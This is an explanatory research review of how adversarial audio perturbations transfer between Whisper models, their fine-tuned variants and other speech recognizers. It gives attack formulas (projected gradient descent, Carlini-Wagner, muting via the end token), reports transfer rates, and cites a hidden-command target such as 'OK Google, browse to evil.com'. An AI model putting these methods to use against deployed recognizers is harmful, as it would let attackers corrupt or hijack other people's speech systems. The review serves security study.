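# Transfer of adversarial audio between Whisper models, their fine-tuned variants and other speech recognizers

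## The Whisper models and how transfer is measured

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI first released in 2022, along with the trained weights. Anyone can download and run the models, and organizations often train them further on their own recordings and deploy a private version. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to make a speech recognizer fail. Computing one usually requires the weights of the model under attack. The perturbation transfers if it also works on a model that was not used to compute it. If transfer is reliable, an attacker needs only public weights to make a private system fail.

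A checkpoint is one released set of trained weights. The source model is the model an attacker uses to compute the perturbation, and the target model receives that perturbation unchanged. The published results on Whisper seem to disagree about how much transfer to expect. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, made short sounds that silence one Whisper model almost completely, and found that these had no effect on Whisper models of other sizes. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, computed perturbations on public checkpoints and found that they badly degraded the performance of models fine-tuned from those checkpoints. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two papers differ in the kind of attack, in what the source and target have in common, and in how they score success.

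### From audio to text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the original Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with its accompanying transcripts. They called the supervision "weak" because they filtered out much of the bad text but did not have people check each transcript. About 117,000 of those hours are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 pair speech in other languages with an English translation.

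The software first converts a recording to 16,000 samples per second and processes it in 30-second windows. For each window it computes a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with 3,000 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds. Each column gives the logarithm of the sound's strength in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. Two small convolution layers reduce the 3,000 columns to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds. The encoder, a stack of Transformer layers, then turns these into 1,500 vectors, each containing information about its own instant and the surrounding speech.

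The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a vocabulary of more than 50,000. In the compact notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), each step yields a probability for every candidate token,

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c),$$

where $h$ is the encoder's output, $y_{<i}$ the text so far and $c$ a short prompt. In the simplest procedure the software takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again. The common default, beam search, keeps the five best partial transcripts alive instead of one.

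Each stage of this design is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how a tiny change in any one audio sample would alter the probability of any piece of text. The decoder also takes its own earlier output as input, so one wrong token early on can cause errors in the rest of the transcript.

Some tokens stand for instructions instead of words. A multilingual Whisper model begins with a token that marks the start of the transcript, then one for the language (there are 99), then one for the task, either transcription or translation into English. The English-only models skip the language and task tokens. Another token marks a window without speech. The transcript ends when the decoder emits the end token, even if audio remains. Radford and colleagues call this the end-of-transcript token, and Raina and colleagues call it the end-of-text token. An attack can target any of these tokens just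 as it can target words, and the end token is the obvious target because a model that emits it first transcribes nothing.

### What two Whisper models can have in common

The 2022 release came in five sizes. The encoder and decoder each have the number of layers shown in the table, and the width is the number of entries in each internal vector.

| Size | Layers | Width | Parameters | English-only version |
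|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 | 384 | 39 million | yes |
| base | 6 | 512 | 74 million | yes |
| small | 12 | 768 | 244 million | yes |
| medium | 24 | 1,024 | 769 million | yes |
| large | 32 | 1,280 | 1,550 million | no |

Whisper tiny and Whisper large share no trained parameters, since tiny's weight matrices are built for vectors of 384 entries and large's for vectors of 1,280. But Radford and colleagues trained all sizes with the same recipe, to predict the next token of a transcript from a spectrogram, with about a million updates on batches of 256 audio segments. The English-only versions follow the same recipe but use only English data. Olivier and Raj (2022) report 438,000 hours of it in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

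A fine-tuned derivative, by contrast, begins as an exact copy of its parent, a public checkpoint. Further training then changes the copied weights, though the change can be modest. In their main experiments, for example, Nafez and colleagues made four passes over roughly 30 hours of speech in one language, with a small learning rate.

Some models fall between these cases because they inherit only part of another model's weights. According to the model card of OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the developers cut the decoder of the later checkpoint large-v3 from 32 layers to 4 and fine-tuned the remaining model. It has 809 million parameters, about half as many as large, according to OpenAI's *Whisper* code repository. Distilled models, which learn to reproduce a larger model's output, also belong in this group if they start with layers copied from the larger model.

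A difference in transfer between these groups may not come from shared weights alone, because a derivative also has the same number of layers, the same width and normally the same vocabulary as its parent, while two Whisper sizes differ in layers and width. Isolating the effect of the weights would require comparing two checkpoints of identical shape, trained on identical data from different random starting points. OpenAI's releases offer only approximations of such a pair. Whisper tiny and its English-only version have the same shape but different training data and vocabularies. Large and large-v2 come closer, since Radford and colleagues describe large-v2 as an additional model, which they trained for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and with extra regularization (random disturbances during training that discourage memorizing).

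### Kinds of perturbation and how an attacker computes one

An attacker computes an input-specific perturbation for a single recording. A universal perturbation is meant to work on any recording, so the attacker computes it only once. Most attacks add the perturbation on top of the speech, but Raina and colleagues put theirs before it, as a segment of 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples).

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. A targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose beforehand; Olivier and Raj used the sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and counted only exact matches as successes. Muting is a targeted attack whose chosen output is the empty transcript. It is easier than forcing a sentence because only the first token has to change, though at that token the attack either succeeds completely or fails.

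Targeted attacks on whole sentences take much more computing time than untargeted attacks. For Whisper medium, Olivier and Raj needed about 25 minutes per recording for a targeted attack and about two for an untargeted one. They found the first token particularly hard to push towards the chosen sentence, so they doubled its weight in the calculation.

The standard method for the untargeted case is projected gradient descent. Write $x$ for the recording, $y$ for its correct transcript, $f$ for the source model and $L$ for the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct transcript less probability. Starting from $\delta_0 = 0$, the attacker repeats

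$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\bigl(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k),\,y)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ has one entry for each audio sample, and the sign of that entry gives the direction of change that raises the loss. Each step moves every sample by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. Clipping then keeps each sample's total change within the limit $\epsilon$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen text and moves the samples in the direction that lowers the loss. A universal attack computes a single $\delta$ over many recordings.

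Olivier and Raj take 200 steps. Nafez and colleagues take 50, keep part of the direction of earlier steps, and halve $\alpha$ whenever ten steps in a row fail to raise the loss. In a transfer attack the formula does not include the target model, whereas a white-box attack uses the gradients of the same model it is tested on.

How large a change the attacker may make is usually a matter of signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the speech with the perturbation in decibels:

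$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}.$$

At a given signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, the perturbation's root-mean-square level is $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$ times that of the speech. This is 4.5% at 27 dB (the limit in Nafez and colleagues' main tests), 1.8% at 35 dB and exactly 1% at 40 dB. To guarantee 27 dB, they set $\epsilon$ to 4.5% of each recording's level, so louder recordings allow larger perturbations.

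A listener would probably notice a perturbation at an SNR of 27 dB. On about four hours of Polish speech, Nafez and colleagues obtained an automatic intelligibility score of 0.97 out of 1 but a quality score of only 3.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5, and they describe a faint hiss in the pauses between words. A 27 dB perturbation has about four and a half times the amplitude of a 40 dB one, so if one study finds transfer at 27 dB and another finds little at 40 dB, the difference in level alone may explain the different results. A segment that plays before the speech never overlaps with it and so has no SNR in this sense. Raina and colleagues instead capped the segment's amplitude at 0.02.

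### Why a perturbation would carry over

For a small perturbation, calculus gives a first estimate of what happens on the target model $t$:

$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) \approx \nabla L_t(x)\cdot\delta.$$

Nafez and colleagues approximate the rise in each model's loss, source or target, as the inner product of that model's gradient with the perturbation $\delta$. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to suit the source's gradient, so transfer depends on how closely the two gradients align.

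Suppose a toy recording has three samples, the source gradient is $(3, -2, 1)$, the target gradient is $(2, -1, -1)$, and no sample can change by more than $e$. The best perturbation for the source follows the signs of its gradient, which gives $\delta = (e, -e, e)$. This raises the source's loss by $3e + 2e + e = 6e$. It raises the target's loss by only $2e + e - e = 2e$, because the change to the third sample lowers that loss. An attacker with access to the target would have chosen $(e, -e, -e)$ and raised its loss by $4e$. The transferred perturbation therefore raises the target's loss by a third as much as the source's, and by half as much as the best perturbation for the target would.

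The same calculation holds for recordings of any length. Let $p$ be the share of the target gradient's total magnitude that falls on samples where the source and target gradients have the same sign. A sign perturbation made on the source then achieves $2p - 1$ times the gain of the best perturbation made on the target itself. In the example, $p$ is three quarters, so the ratio is one half. If the gradients are unrelated, $p$ will be close to one half and almost nothing transfers.

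Even a small agreement has a large effect. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples. If their gradient entries were all of similar size, a perturbation with random signs would typically change the loss by only about 1/400 of the largest possible gain, and would lower it as often as raise it. An attacker with $p = 0.55$ gets a tenth of the largest possible gain, about forty times the typical effect of random signs. This is also why a computed perturbation can ruin a transcript at a level where ordinary noise does nothing.

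Shared weights should favor transfer because a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, so $p$ equals one for any recording and transcript before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then lowers $p$, but how quickly is an open question. Two model sizes trained with the same recipe don't start out identical. Their gradients will agree only to the extent that similar data led them to rely on the same features of speech, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

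This first-order account has two limits. It describes small changes, and an attack of 50 or 200 steps may change the audio enough that the loss is no longer close to linear. Nafez and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which first-order terms explained much of the observed vulnerability at realistic perturbation sizes. The second limit seems more serious for Whisper. The decoder's text changes only when another token scores higher than the one it would have written, so a perturbation can raise the target model's loss without changing any words. An untargeted attack can succeed by changing the token at any of many positions, but a muting segment has to raise the end token above more than 50,000 others at the first position. If it raises the end token only halfway, the transcript is unaffected. A muting segment can therefore fail to transfer at all even when the models' gradients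 agree somewhat.

### Word error rate and the transfer ratio

Most studies score the damage by word error rate (WER): the words that the model substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit. If the speaker says "close the window" and the model writes "thank you thank you thank you", there are three substitutions and three insertions, so the WER is 6/3, or 200%. An empty transcript has three deletions and a WER of 100%, so it counts as a smaller error than the repeated phrase, though a user might find it worse.

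Nafez and colleagues attribute Whisper's highest scores to the decoder's use of its own earlier output as input. Once the perturbation has corrupted the encoder's vectors, the decoder may get stuck in a loop or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one of their examples, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train that arrived ten minutes late as a subtitling credit and a message thanking the audience for watching. That output is shorter than the original sentence and scores exactly 100%. Scores far above 100% mostly reflect the length of the output.

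WER also depends on how the scorer treats spelling and punctuation. Radford and colleagues standardize the text before scoring, which cut WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as a space inside contractions. It is therefore safer to compare WERs within one study than to compare absolute figures across studies.

The transfer ratio uses such differences. It divides the rise in the target's WER by the rise in the source's WER under the same perturbation:

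$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{WER}_t(x+\delta) - \mathrm{WER}_t(x)}{\mathrm{WER}_s(x+\delta) - \mathrm{WER}_s(x)}.$$

The transfer ratio is the target model's increase in word error rate (WER) divided by the source model's increase, and it can be calculated from published error rates. If a perturbation raises the source's WER from 5% to 105% and the target's from 10% to 40%, the ratio is 30/100, or 0.3. If the target's WER were already 35% on clean audio, the same final 40% would give a ratio of only 0.05, so a result is hard to interpret without the clean WER. Runaway insertions in the source's transcript can also inflate the denominator and make transfer look weaker than it is.

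Even a correct ratio of 0.3 does not show whether the attack exploited something the two models share. If random noise at the same level also raises the target's WER to 38%, nearly all of the damage comes from the target's general weakness with noisy audio. This weakness varies widely among Whisper models. Olivier and Raj added white noise as strong as the speech itself to clean English recordings, and WER rose from 5.8% to 93.2% on tiny but only from 1.6% to 32.6% on large. On large, a white-box perturbation at a hundredth of the speech's level did about as much damage as the white noise. The noise control therefore has to be measured on the same target, ideally at the same level as the attack.

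Comparing an attack with louder ordinary noise can also help show that loudness doesn't explain the attack's effect. Nafez and colleagues mixed babble from many voices into Polish speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which gave the babble four times the amplitude of their attack. The error rate of a fine-tuned Whisper medium rose only from 9.6% to 12.9%. If a perturbation at 27 dB raises the same model's error rate far more, loudness cannot be the reason.

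Readers also need the white-box result on the same target, which shows how much damage a direct attack could do. If a direct attack on the target in the invented example reaches 42%, the transferred perturbation has achieved 30 of 32 possible points, and having the weights would hardly have helped the attacker. If the direct attack reaches 120%, keeping the weights private still provides most of its protection. The transfer ratio is 0.3 in both cases. The white-box result is often missing. Nafez and colleagues describe transfer to fine-tuned models as close to white-box strength, but they report direct attacks only on targets trained with a defence. For ordinarily fine-tuned targets, they offer the transferred result as a lower bound.

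WER is a clumsy measure of muting. Raina and colleagues count the share of recordings on which the model outputs the end token first, and the average number of words it still writes. As a control, they put a random segment of audio before the speech, and the models behaved as they did with no attack. Any muting on a target model is therefore unlikely to come simply from an odd noise at the start.

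## Transfer between independently trained recognizers

Before Whisper, researchers who attacked speech recognizers mostly worked with DeepSpeech, whose best-known open-source version comes from Mozilla. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns a character or a blank to each frame of about 20 milliseconds and then merges the repeats, so "ccaaatt" becomes "cat". Its network is recurrent, meaning it reads the frames in order and retains information from earlier ones. Experiments on DeepSpeech and its contemporaries are the baseline for Whisper. Their main result is that a perturbation computed to make one model output a chosen sentence hardly ever makes another model output it.

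### Models that differ only in the random seed

Later papers mostly rely on an experiment by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) in *SoK*, a computer security survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge". For the survey, they also wrote to researchers who had developed earlier attacks. Most of those who had used a model's gradients replied that they had not tested transfer and did not expect any.

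Abdullah and colleagues then trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings, until the models reached a WER of 8%. All nine had the same architecture, training data and settings. Only the random seed differed, the number that determines the starting weights. From the test recordings they took 98 that every model transcribed correctly, and they chose 11 target phrases such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They used the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a quiet perturbation that yields the chosen text $y_t$. In its usual form the attacker solves

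$$\min_\delta\; c\,L(f(x+\delta),\,y_t) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $c$ sets how much the text matters relative to the loudness of the perturbation.

The attack produced 17,243 audio samples that the source model transcribed as the target phrase. Abdullah and colleagues tested these on the other models, and the phrase never appeared, even among the ten most likely transcripts. They repeated the test with projected gradient descent, keeping only samples that the source model transcribed with a confidence above 0.9, and again found no transfer in about 240,000 samples. One run of the attack could yield many samples, so the evidence is less varied than it would be with the same number of independent samples. The first test used 98 recordings and 11 phrases, which make 1,078 combinations with about 16 samples each. Still, the lack of any transfer across these combinations is striking because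 the models were so similar.

Adversarial audio transferred no better between models trained with the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, so two training runs diverge even from identical starting weights. Since a shared random starting point was not enough for a phrase to transfer, if a fine-tuned Whisper model does inherit its parent's weaknesses, the likely cause is what the parent had learned before fine-tuning.

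Some targets did transfer when Abdullah and colleagues chose the transcript that the source model ranked second most likely, rather than an unrelated command. This transcript might differ from the correct one by a word or two. Another model output the chosen text in 6.5% of cases when the perturbation had low distortion and in 40% when it had high distortion. With the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. The models were the same throughout, so the strength of the perturbation alone raised the rates at least sixfold.

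The experiment does not establish whether untargeted attacks transfer. Abdullah and colleagues counted only exact matches with the target text, and their tables do not show whether the other models still transcribed the original speech correctly.

### Damage without the chosen phrase

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of error in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*. They compared DeepSpeech 2 with an encoder-decoder Transformer (the same type of model as Whisper) built in the Espresso framework. They trained both on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech and tested them on 100 recordings.

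Their strongest attack targeted a specific phrase and used a model of human hearing to hide the perturbation. It almost always succeeded on the model used to create it, with a WER against the chosen phrase of 5.1% on DeepSpeech and 4.0% on Espresso. The phrase did not transfer to the other model, where the WERs were 99.5% and 102.3%. However, perturbations made on Espresso still raised DeepSpeech's WER against the speaker's actual words from 10.9% to 81.2%. Those made on DeepSpeech raised Espresso's only from 4.4% to 17.9%.

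The 81.2% figure is weak evidence of a shared vulnerability. Żelasko and colleagues suggest that the high magnitude of the perturbations generated on Espresso may explain the figure. The attack on Espresso started with an amplitude limit of 0.75, compared with 0.01 for the attack on DeepSpeech. The transfer test also had no control with ordinary noise at the same level.

Much less transferred with an amplitude limit of 0.001 for both models. Seven steps of projected gradient descent on Espresso raised DeepSpeech's WER by 2.8 points, while a direct attack raised it by 35.5. The perturbations from that direct attack raised Espresso's WER by only 3.6 points, a transfer ratio of about 0.1. Attacking Espresso directly raised its WER by just 3.5 points, because seven steps were too few to have much effect on it.

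### Why a whole phrase rarely survives the move

Nafez and colleagues point out that targeted attacks are harder partly because the chosen output is often long. Each extra character is another chance for the attack to fail. Suppose a perturbation gives the target model an 80% chance of writing the attacker's character at each position, independently of the others. The model then writes all 13 characters of "Open the door", including spaces, in only $0.8^{13}$, or 5.5%, of cases. In nearly all the other cases the transcript is still wrong, which would be enough for an untargeted attack to succeed.

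In practice, errors depend on one another. In a decoder like Whisper's, a correct beginning may make the rest of a common phrase more likely, and one wrong token can lead to further errors.

In 2022 Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues measured the effect of length and five other factors on transfer in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They first changed one component of DeepSpeech at a time, but the transfer rate was always 0%. So they built a toy recognizer with about 250,000 parameters for one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings, including the seed, and computed 4,050 perturbed recordings without a fixed limit on the amplitude. Then they counted how often another copy output the number the attacker had chosen.

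| Change to the toy recognizer | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of hand-designed sound features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 19% |

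The images in the last row went through a speech recognizer, each as one long sequence of pixels, so their result doesn't show that images are harder to attack than speech. Abdullah and colleagues found a transfer rate of 100% with an ordinary image classifier of similar size. The rate for speech with a single label is within one percentage point of that, so sound itself does not prevent transfer.

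The rate for four numbers is close to what would be expected if each number transferred independently at the original rate of 42%, which gives $0.42^4$, or about 3%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. The effect of vocabulary is less clear, because with 30 words the five copies also agreed less often on clean recordings (87% of the time instead of 92%), which may explain some of the lost transfer. Abdullah and colleagues think the drop in agreement is too small to explain most of it.

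The hand-designed features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the spectrum of each frame in a few numbers. Abdullah and colleagues believe these features smooth out detail that an attack could otherwise exploit. Without them, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500. The researchers interpret this drop as overfitting, in which the perturbation fits its source model more closely the longer the attack runs.

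None of these effects has been demonstrated in a recognizer of realistic size. Removing the recurrent layer had doubled the transfer rate in the toy recognizer, but when Abdullah and colleagues trained several larger models without one on LibriSpeech, they still saw no transfer. They attribute this to the models' size and the complexity of their output, which would keep the rate at zero regardless of the other factors.

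Whisper has no recurrent layers, but it has a fixed filter bank at its input and produces long transcripts from a large vocabulary. If the toy results apply to Whisper at all, an attack that targets a chosen sentence should therefore rarely transfer between separately trained Whisper models. However, output length can't explain why muting segments fail to transfer between Whisper sizes, because muting depends on a single token.

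### Robust perturbations or similar models

At least one gradient-based attack transferred before 2020. CommanderSong hides spoken commands in music. Its developers computed the perturbations on the open-source toolkit Kaldi, and the perturbations also worked on a recognizer from the Chinese company iFlytek, but not on DeepSpeech. In *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model. They name fine-tuned models as a possible exception to their negative result, because fine-tuning may leave a model's decision boundaries largely unchanged.

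*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains the same case differently. CommanderSong's developers had used random noise when computing the perturbation, to make it more robust. Chen and colleagues argue that this robustness may matter more than any similarity between the models, and that the perturbations in *SoK* failed because they fitted one DeepSpeech model too closely.

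To test this, they began with the same Carlini-Wagner attack, added a noise model, and confined the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz. They hid ten everyday commands in two-second clips of songs, using DeepSpeech 0.1.0 as the source, and saved 150 samples per command. Five of the ten commands transferred. The table shows how many samples worked on the source and how many of those also worked on other recognizers.

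| Command | DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (source) | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft speech service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

Chen and colleagues also computed perturbations on a Kaldi model for two other commands, and these worked on both Google's and Microsoft's services.

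Their scoring was lenient. They put an extra word before each command and ignored it when scoring, and they counted an attack as successful if the command appeared among the ten most likely transcripts for DeepSpeech or the five most likely for Microsoft. Lenient scoring doesn't explain the disagreement with *SoK*, where the phrases were missing from the top ten as well.

Loudness may explain much more of the transfer. The signal-to-noise ratios in the table's tests ran from about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation had between 25% and 64% of the song's amplitude, compared with 4.5% in Nafez and colleagues' main tests. Chen and colleagues also found that a perturbation can make DeepSpeech write "weather" from only 120 milliseconds of sound, faster than anyone could say it. Clips of one or two seconds gave the word a timing closer to that of a synthetic voice, and two-second clips worked best.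 A loud perturbation with the timing of speech is close to a quiet recording of the command, which any good recognizer might pick up. That would fit the odd pattern in the last two rows, where Microsoft's unrelated service accepted commands that the next version of DeepSpeech did not. Ruling this out would require mixing a real voice speaking the command into the song at the same level, and the table has no such control.

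The experiments refute the broad claim that gradient-based attacks cannot carry a chosen phrase to an unfamiliar recognizer. They don't overturn the seed result, because Chen and colleagues tested released versions of DeepSpeech instead of models that differed only in the seed. They also didn't report the same attack at the same loudness without the noise model, so their results cannot separate the effect of robustness from that of loudness. The two findings are compatible, because perturbations fitted closely to one model can fail even on a model that differs only in the seed, while loud perturbations built to survive disturbance sometimes work on an unfamiliar recognizer. The sixfold effect of distortion in *SoK* itself supports Chen and colleagues' view that the perturbation is important.

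Later attack designers have largely followed this line. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes such attacks as designed to reduce overfitting to the source model, for instance by computing one perturbation on several models. It also notes that one of these attacks, AdvDDoS, noticeably lowers audio quality. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) steer perturbations towards low-level acoustic features that different recognizers share. They report significantly better transfer on three modern recognizers without a loss of audio quality, but say that existing attacks normally fail to transfer. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, warn against assuming that a weakness of one generation of recognizers carries over to the next, since each generation uses different decoding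 mechanisms.

### Targeted and untargeted transfer on the same models

Before studying Whisper, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran both kinds of attack on the same pairs of recognizers in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. All the recognizers in the table were trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Two are complete encoder-decoder models, one recurrent and one a Transformer. The other two consist of these models' encoders, with CTC decoding in place of the decoder. For the targeted attack, the WER is measured against the attacker's sentence, so a low figure means success and a figure near 100% means failure.

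| Source | Target | Clean WER of target | WER under untargeted attack | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder | Recurrent encoder-decoder (same encoder) | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer encoder | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Recurrent encoder | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |

Where the models share no weights, the untargeted attack adds 9 and 30 points of error and the targeted attack fails. Volume may explain part of the gap between the attacks in the second row, since the untargeted perturbations had an SNR of 25 dB and the targeted ones for the Transformer encoder were much quieter, at 40 dB. For the recurrent encoder, the levels were similar (25 dB untargeted, 23 dB targeted), so volume cannot explain why the targeted attack fails in the other two rows.

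Added noise alone also doesn't seem to explain the 30-point rise. When Olivier and Raj tested the same Transformer model with perturbations from an unrelated speech encoder at 20 dB, which is louder, its WER rose only to 8.4%. The 9-point rise in the second row is less convincing. Perturbations from the unrelated encoder gave the recurrent encoder-decoder a WER of 6.9% at 30 dB and 23.5% at 20 dB, and the second row's 14.1% at 25 dB is between those values.

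The contrast between untargeted and targeted attacks is sharpest in the first row, where both models use the same encoder with identical weights. An untargeted perturbation computed on the encoder alone destroys the full model's transcript, but a targeted one does not make the full model output the attacker's sentence. Olivier and Raj found partial transfer of chosen sentences only between recognizers pretrained on unlabelled speech.

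## Transfer between recognizers with self-supervised pretraining

The recognizers in the older experiments learned only from recordings with transcripts. From about 2020, many developers added a self-supervised pretraining stage before this, in which a network learns from speech without transcripts. The best-known such network is wav2vec 2.0. Its convolution layers turn the raw waveform into a series of vectors. The training procedure hides some of these vectors, and a Transformer must pick the correct match for each gap from a list of candidates. Developers then add an output layer, usually with CTC decoding, and fine-tune the network on transcribed speech.

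Three related networks differ mainly in what they are trained to predict. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden stretch of audio belongs to. WavLM does the same with noise or a second voice mixed in, and data2vec predicts the internal vectors that a copy of itself computes from the complete recording. Their developers pretrained them separately, so a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and a HuBERT recognizer share a broad training recipe but no weights, while two recognizers fine-tuned from one wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint also share their starting weights. Studies of transfer often include both kinds of pair, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of shared weights for an effect of the recipe.

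### Transfer within the wav2vec 2.0 family

In the same study that found no targeted transfer between supervised recognizers, Olivier and Raj also attacked three versions of wav2vec 2.0. Two come from the same pretrained base network, one fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and the other on 100 hours. The third is the large version, which has a different architecture and starting weights. The untargeted perturbations again had an SNR of 25 dB. For the targeted attack, they chose the target from three prepared sentences, using the one closest in length to the real transcript. A low figure in the last column means the attack succeeded.

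| Source | Target | Starting weights | Clean WER of target | WER under untargeted attack | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 hours | Base, 100 hours | shared | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Base, 100 hours | Base, 960 hours | shared | 3.5% | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| Base, 960 hours | Large | separate | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| Large | Base, 960 hours | separate | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |

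The two models in the last row share no weights, yet more than a third of the attacker's words seem to have transferred. Between supervised recognizers, even a pair with an identical encoder had reached only 85.8%. Loudness can't explain the difference, because the targeted perturbations for wav2vec 2.0 were quieter than the recurrent encoder's, which failed to transfer. Their SNR was 35 dB on the base models and 32 dB on the large one, while the recurrent encoder's perturbations had an SNR of 23 dB and so about three to four times the amplitude.

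Still, this result comes from one pair of models and 100 recordings, and the attack worked only from the large model to the base model. Perturbations computed on the base model largely failed to make the large model transcribe the target sentence. The large model's perturbations had about 1.4 times the amplitude of the base model's, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

For untargeted attacks, the advantage over supervised models is smaller. Error rose by 43 and 34 points for the two pairs with separate weights, compared with 30 and 9 points for the supervised pairs without a common encoder at the same SNR.

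Olivier and Raj also ran an attack that needs no transcript. They took the pretrained base network before any fine-tuning, with $c(x)$ standing for the vectors that its Transformer computes from a recording, and looked for the perturbation that moves these vectors furthest:

$$\max_\delta\; \lVert c(x+\delta)-c(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

They then played the perturbed recordings to all seven of their recognizers.

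| Target | Clean WER | WER at 30 dB | WER at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| Transformer encoder | 5.9% | 6.3% | 12.9% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Recurrent encoder | 6.2% | 7.9% | 23.2% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23.5% |

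Whether this attack transfers depends almost entirely on the starting weights. The two recognizers that started from the attacked network's weights fail, while the large wav2vec 2.0 is hardly more vulnerable than the supervised Transformers. This is probably because the attack rewards any change in the vectors, including changes that are meaningful only within the network that produced them. An attack on the transcript has to push the sound towards different words, and two separately trained recognizers can transcribe the altered sound as the same words.

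### A chosen sentence at 30 dB

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, followed up the hint in the last row of the first table. They computed each perturbation on two self-supervised source models together and then tried it on other public recognizers from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, data2vec and WavLM families. In its simplest form, an attack on two sources adds their losses for the chosen sentence $y_t$:

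$$\min_\delta\; L(f_1(x+\delta),\,y_t) + L(f_2(x+\delta),\,y_t) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2.$$

The first-order approximation shows why a second source model helps. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all the models and a model-specific part, and that the model-specific parts are unrelated and similar in size. Adding two gradients doubles the shared part but increases the model-specific part only by a factor of about 1.4, because the two model-specific parts partly cancel. The shared part therefore makes up more of the perturbation, so the perturbation is more likely to affect a third model. If the models share almost nothing, a second source adds little.

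Olivier, Abdullah and Raj made the target models output the chosen sentences with up to 80% accuracy, using noise at an SNR of 30 dB, or 3.2% of the speech's amplitude. The perturbations that transferred commands from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's service had an SNR of 4 to 12 dB, which is 8 to 20 times the amplitude relative to the original audio. No phrase had transferred from the nine DeepSpeech models that differed only in their random seed.

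The 80% is the top of a wide range, and many of the word-level rates elsewhere in the results are 0%. A word-level rate also includes words from partly correct sentences, whereas the DeepSpeech experiment counted only complete phrases. The contrast remains, because the DeepSpeech phrases were missing even from the ten most likely transcripts.

### What the ablation holds fixed

Self-supervised recognizers differ from DeepSpeech in more than their pretraining. They are larger, use Transformers instead of recurrent layers, and take the raw waveform as input. Abdullah and colleagues had found that replacing the recurrent layer or the hand-designed sound features in their toy recognizer raised transfer, so the newer design might have raised transfer even without self-supervised pretraining.

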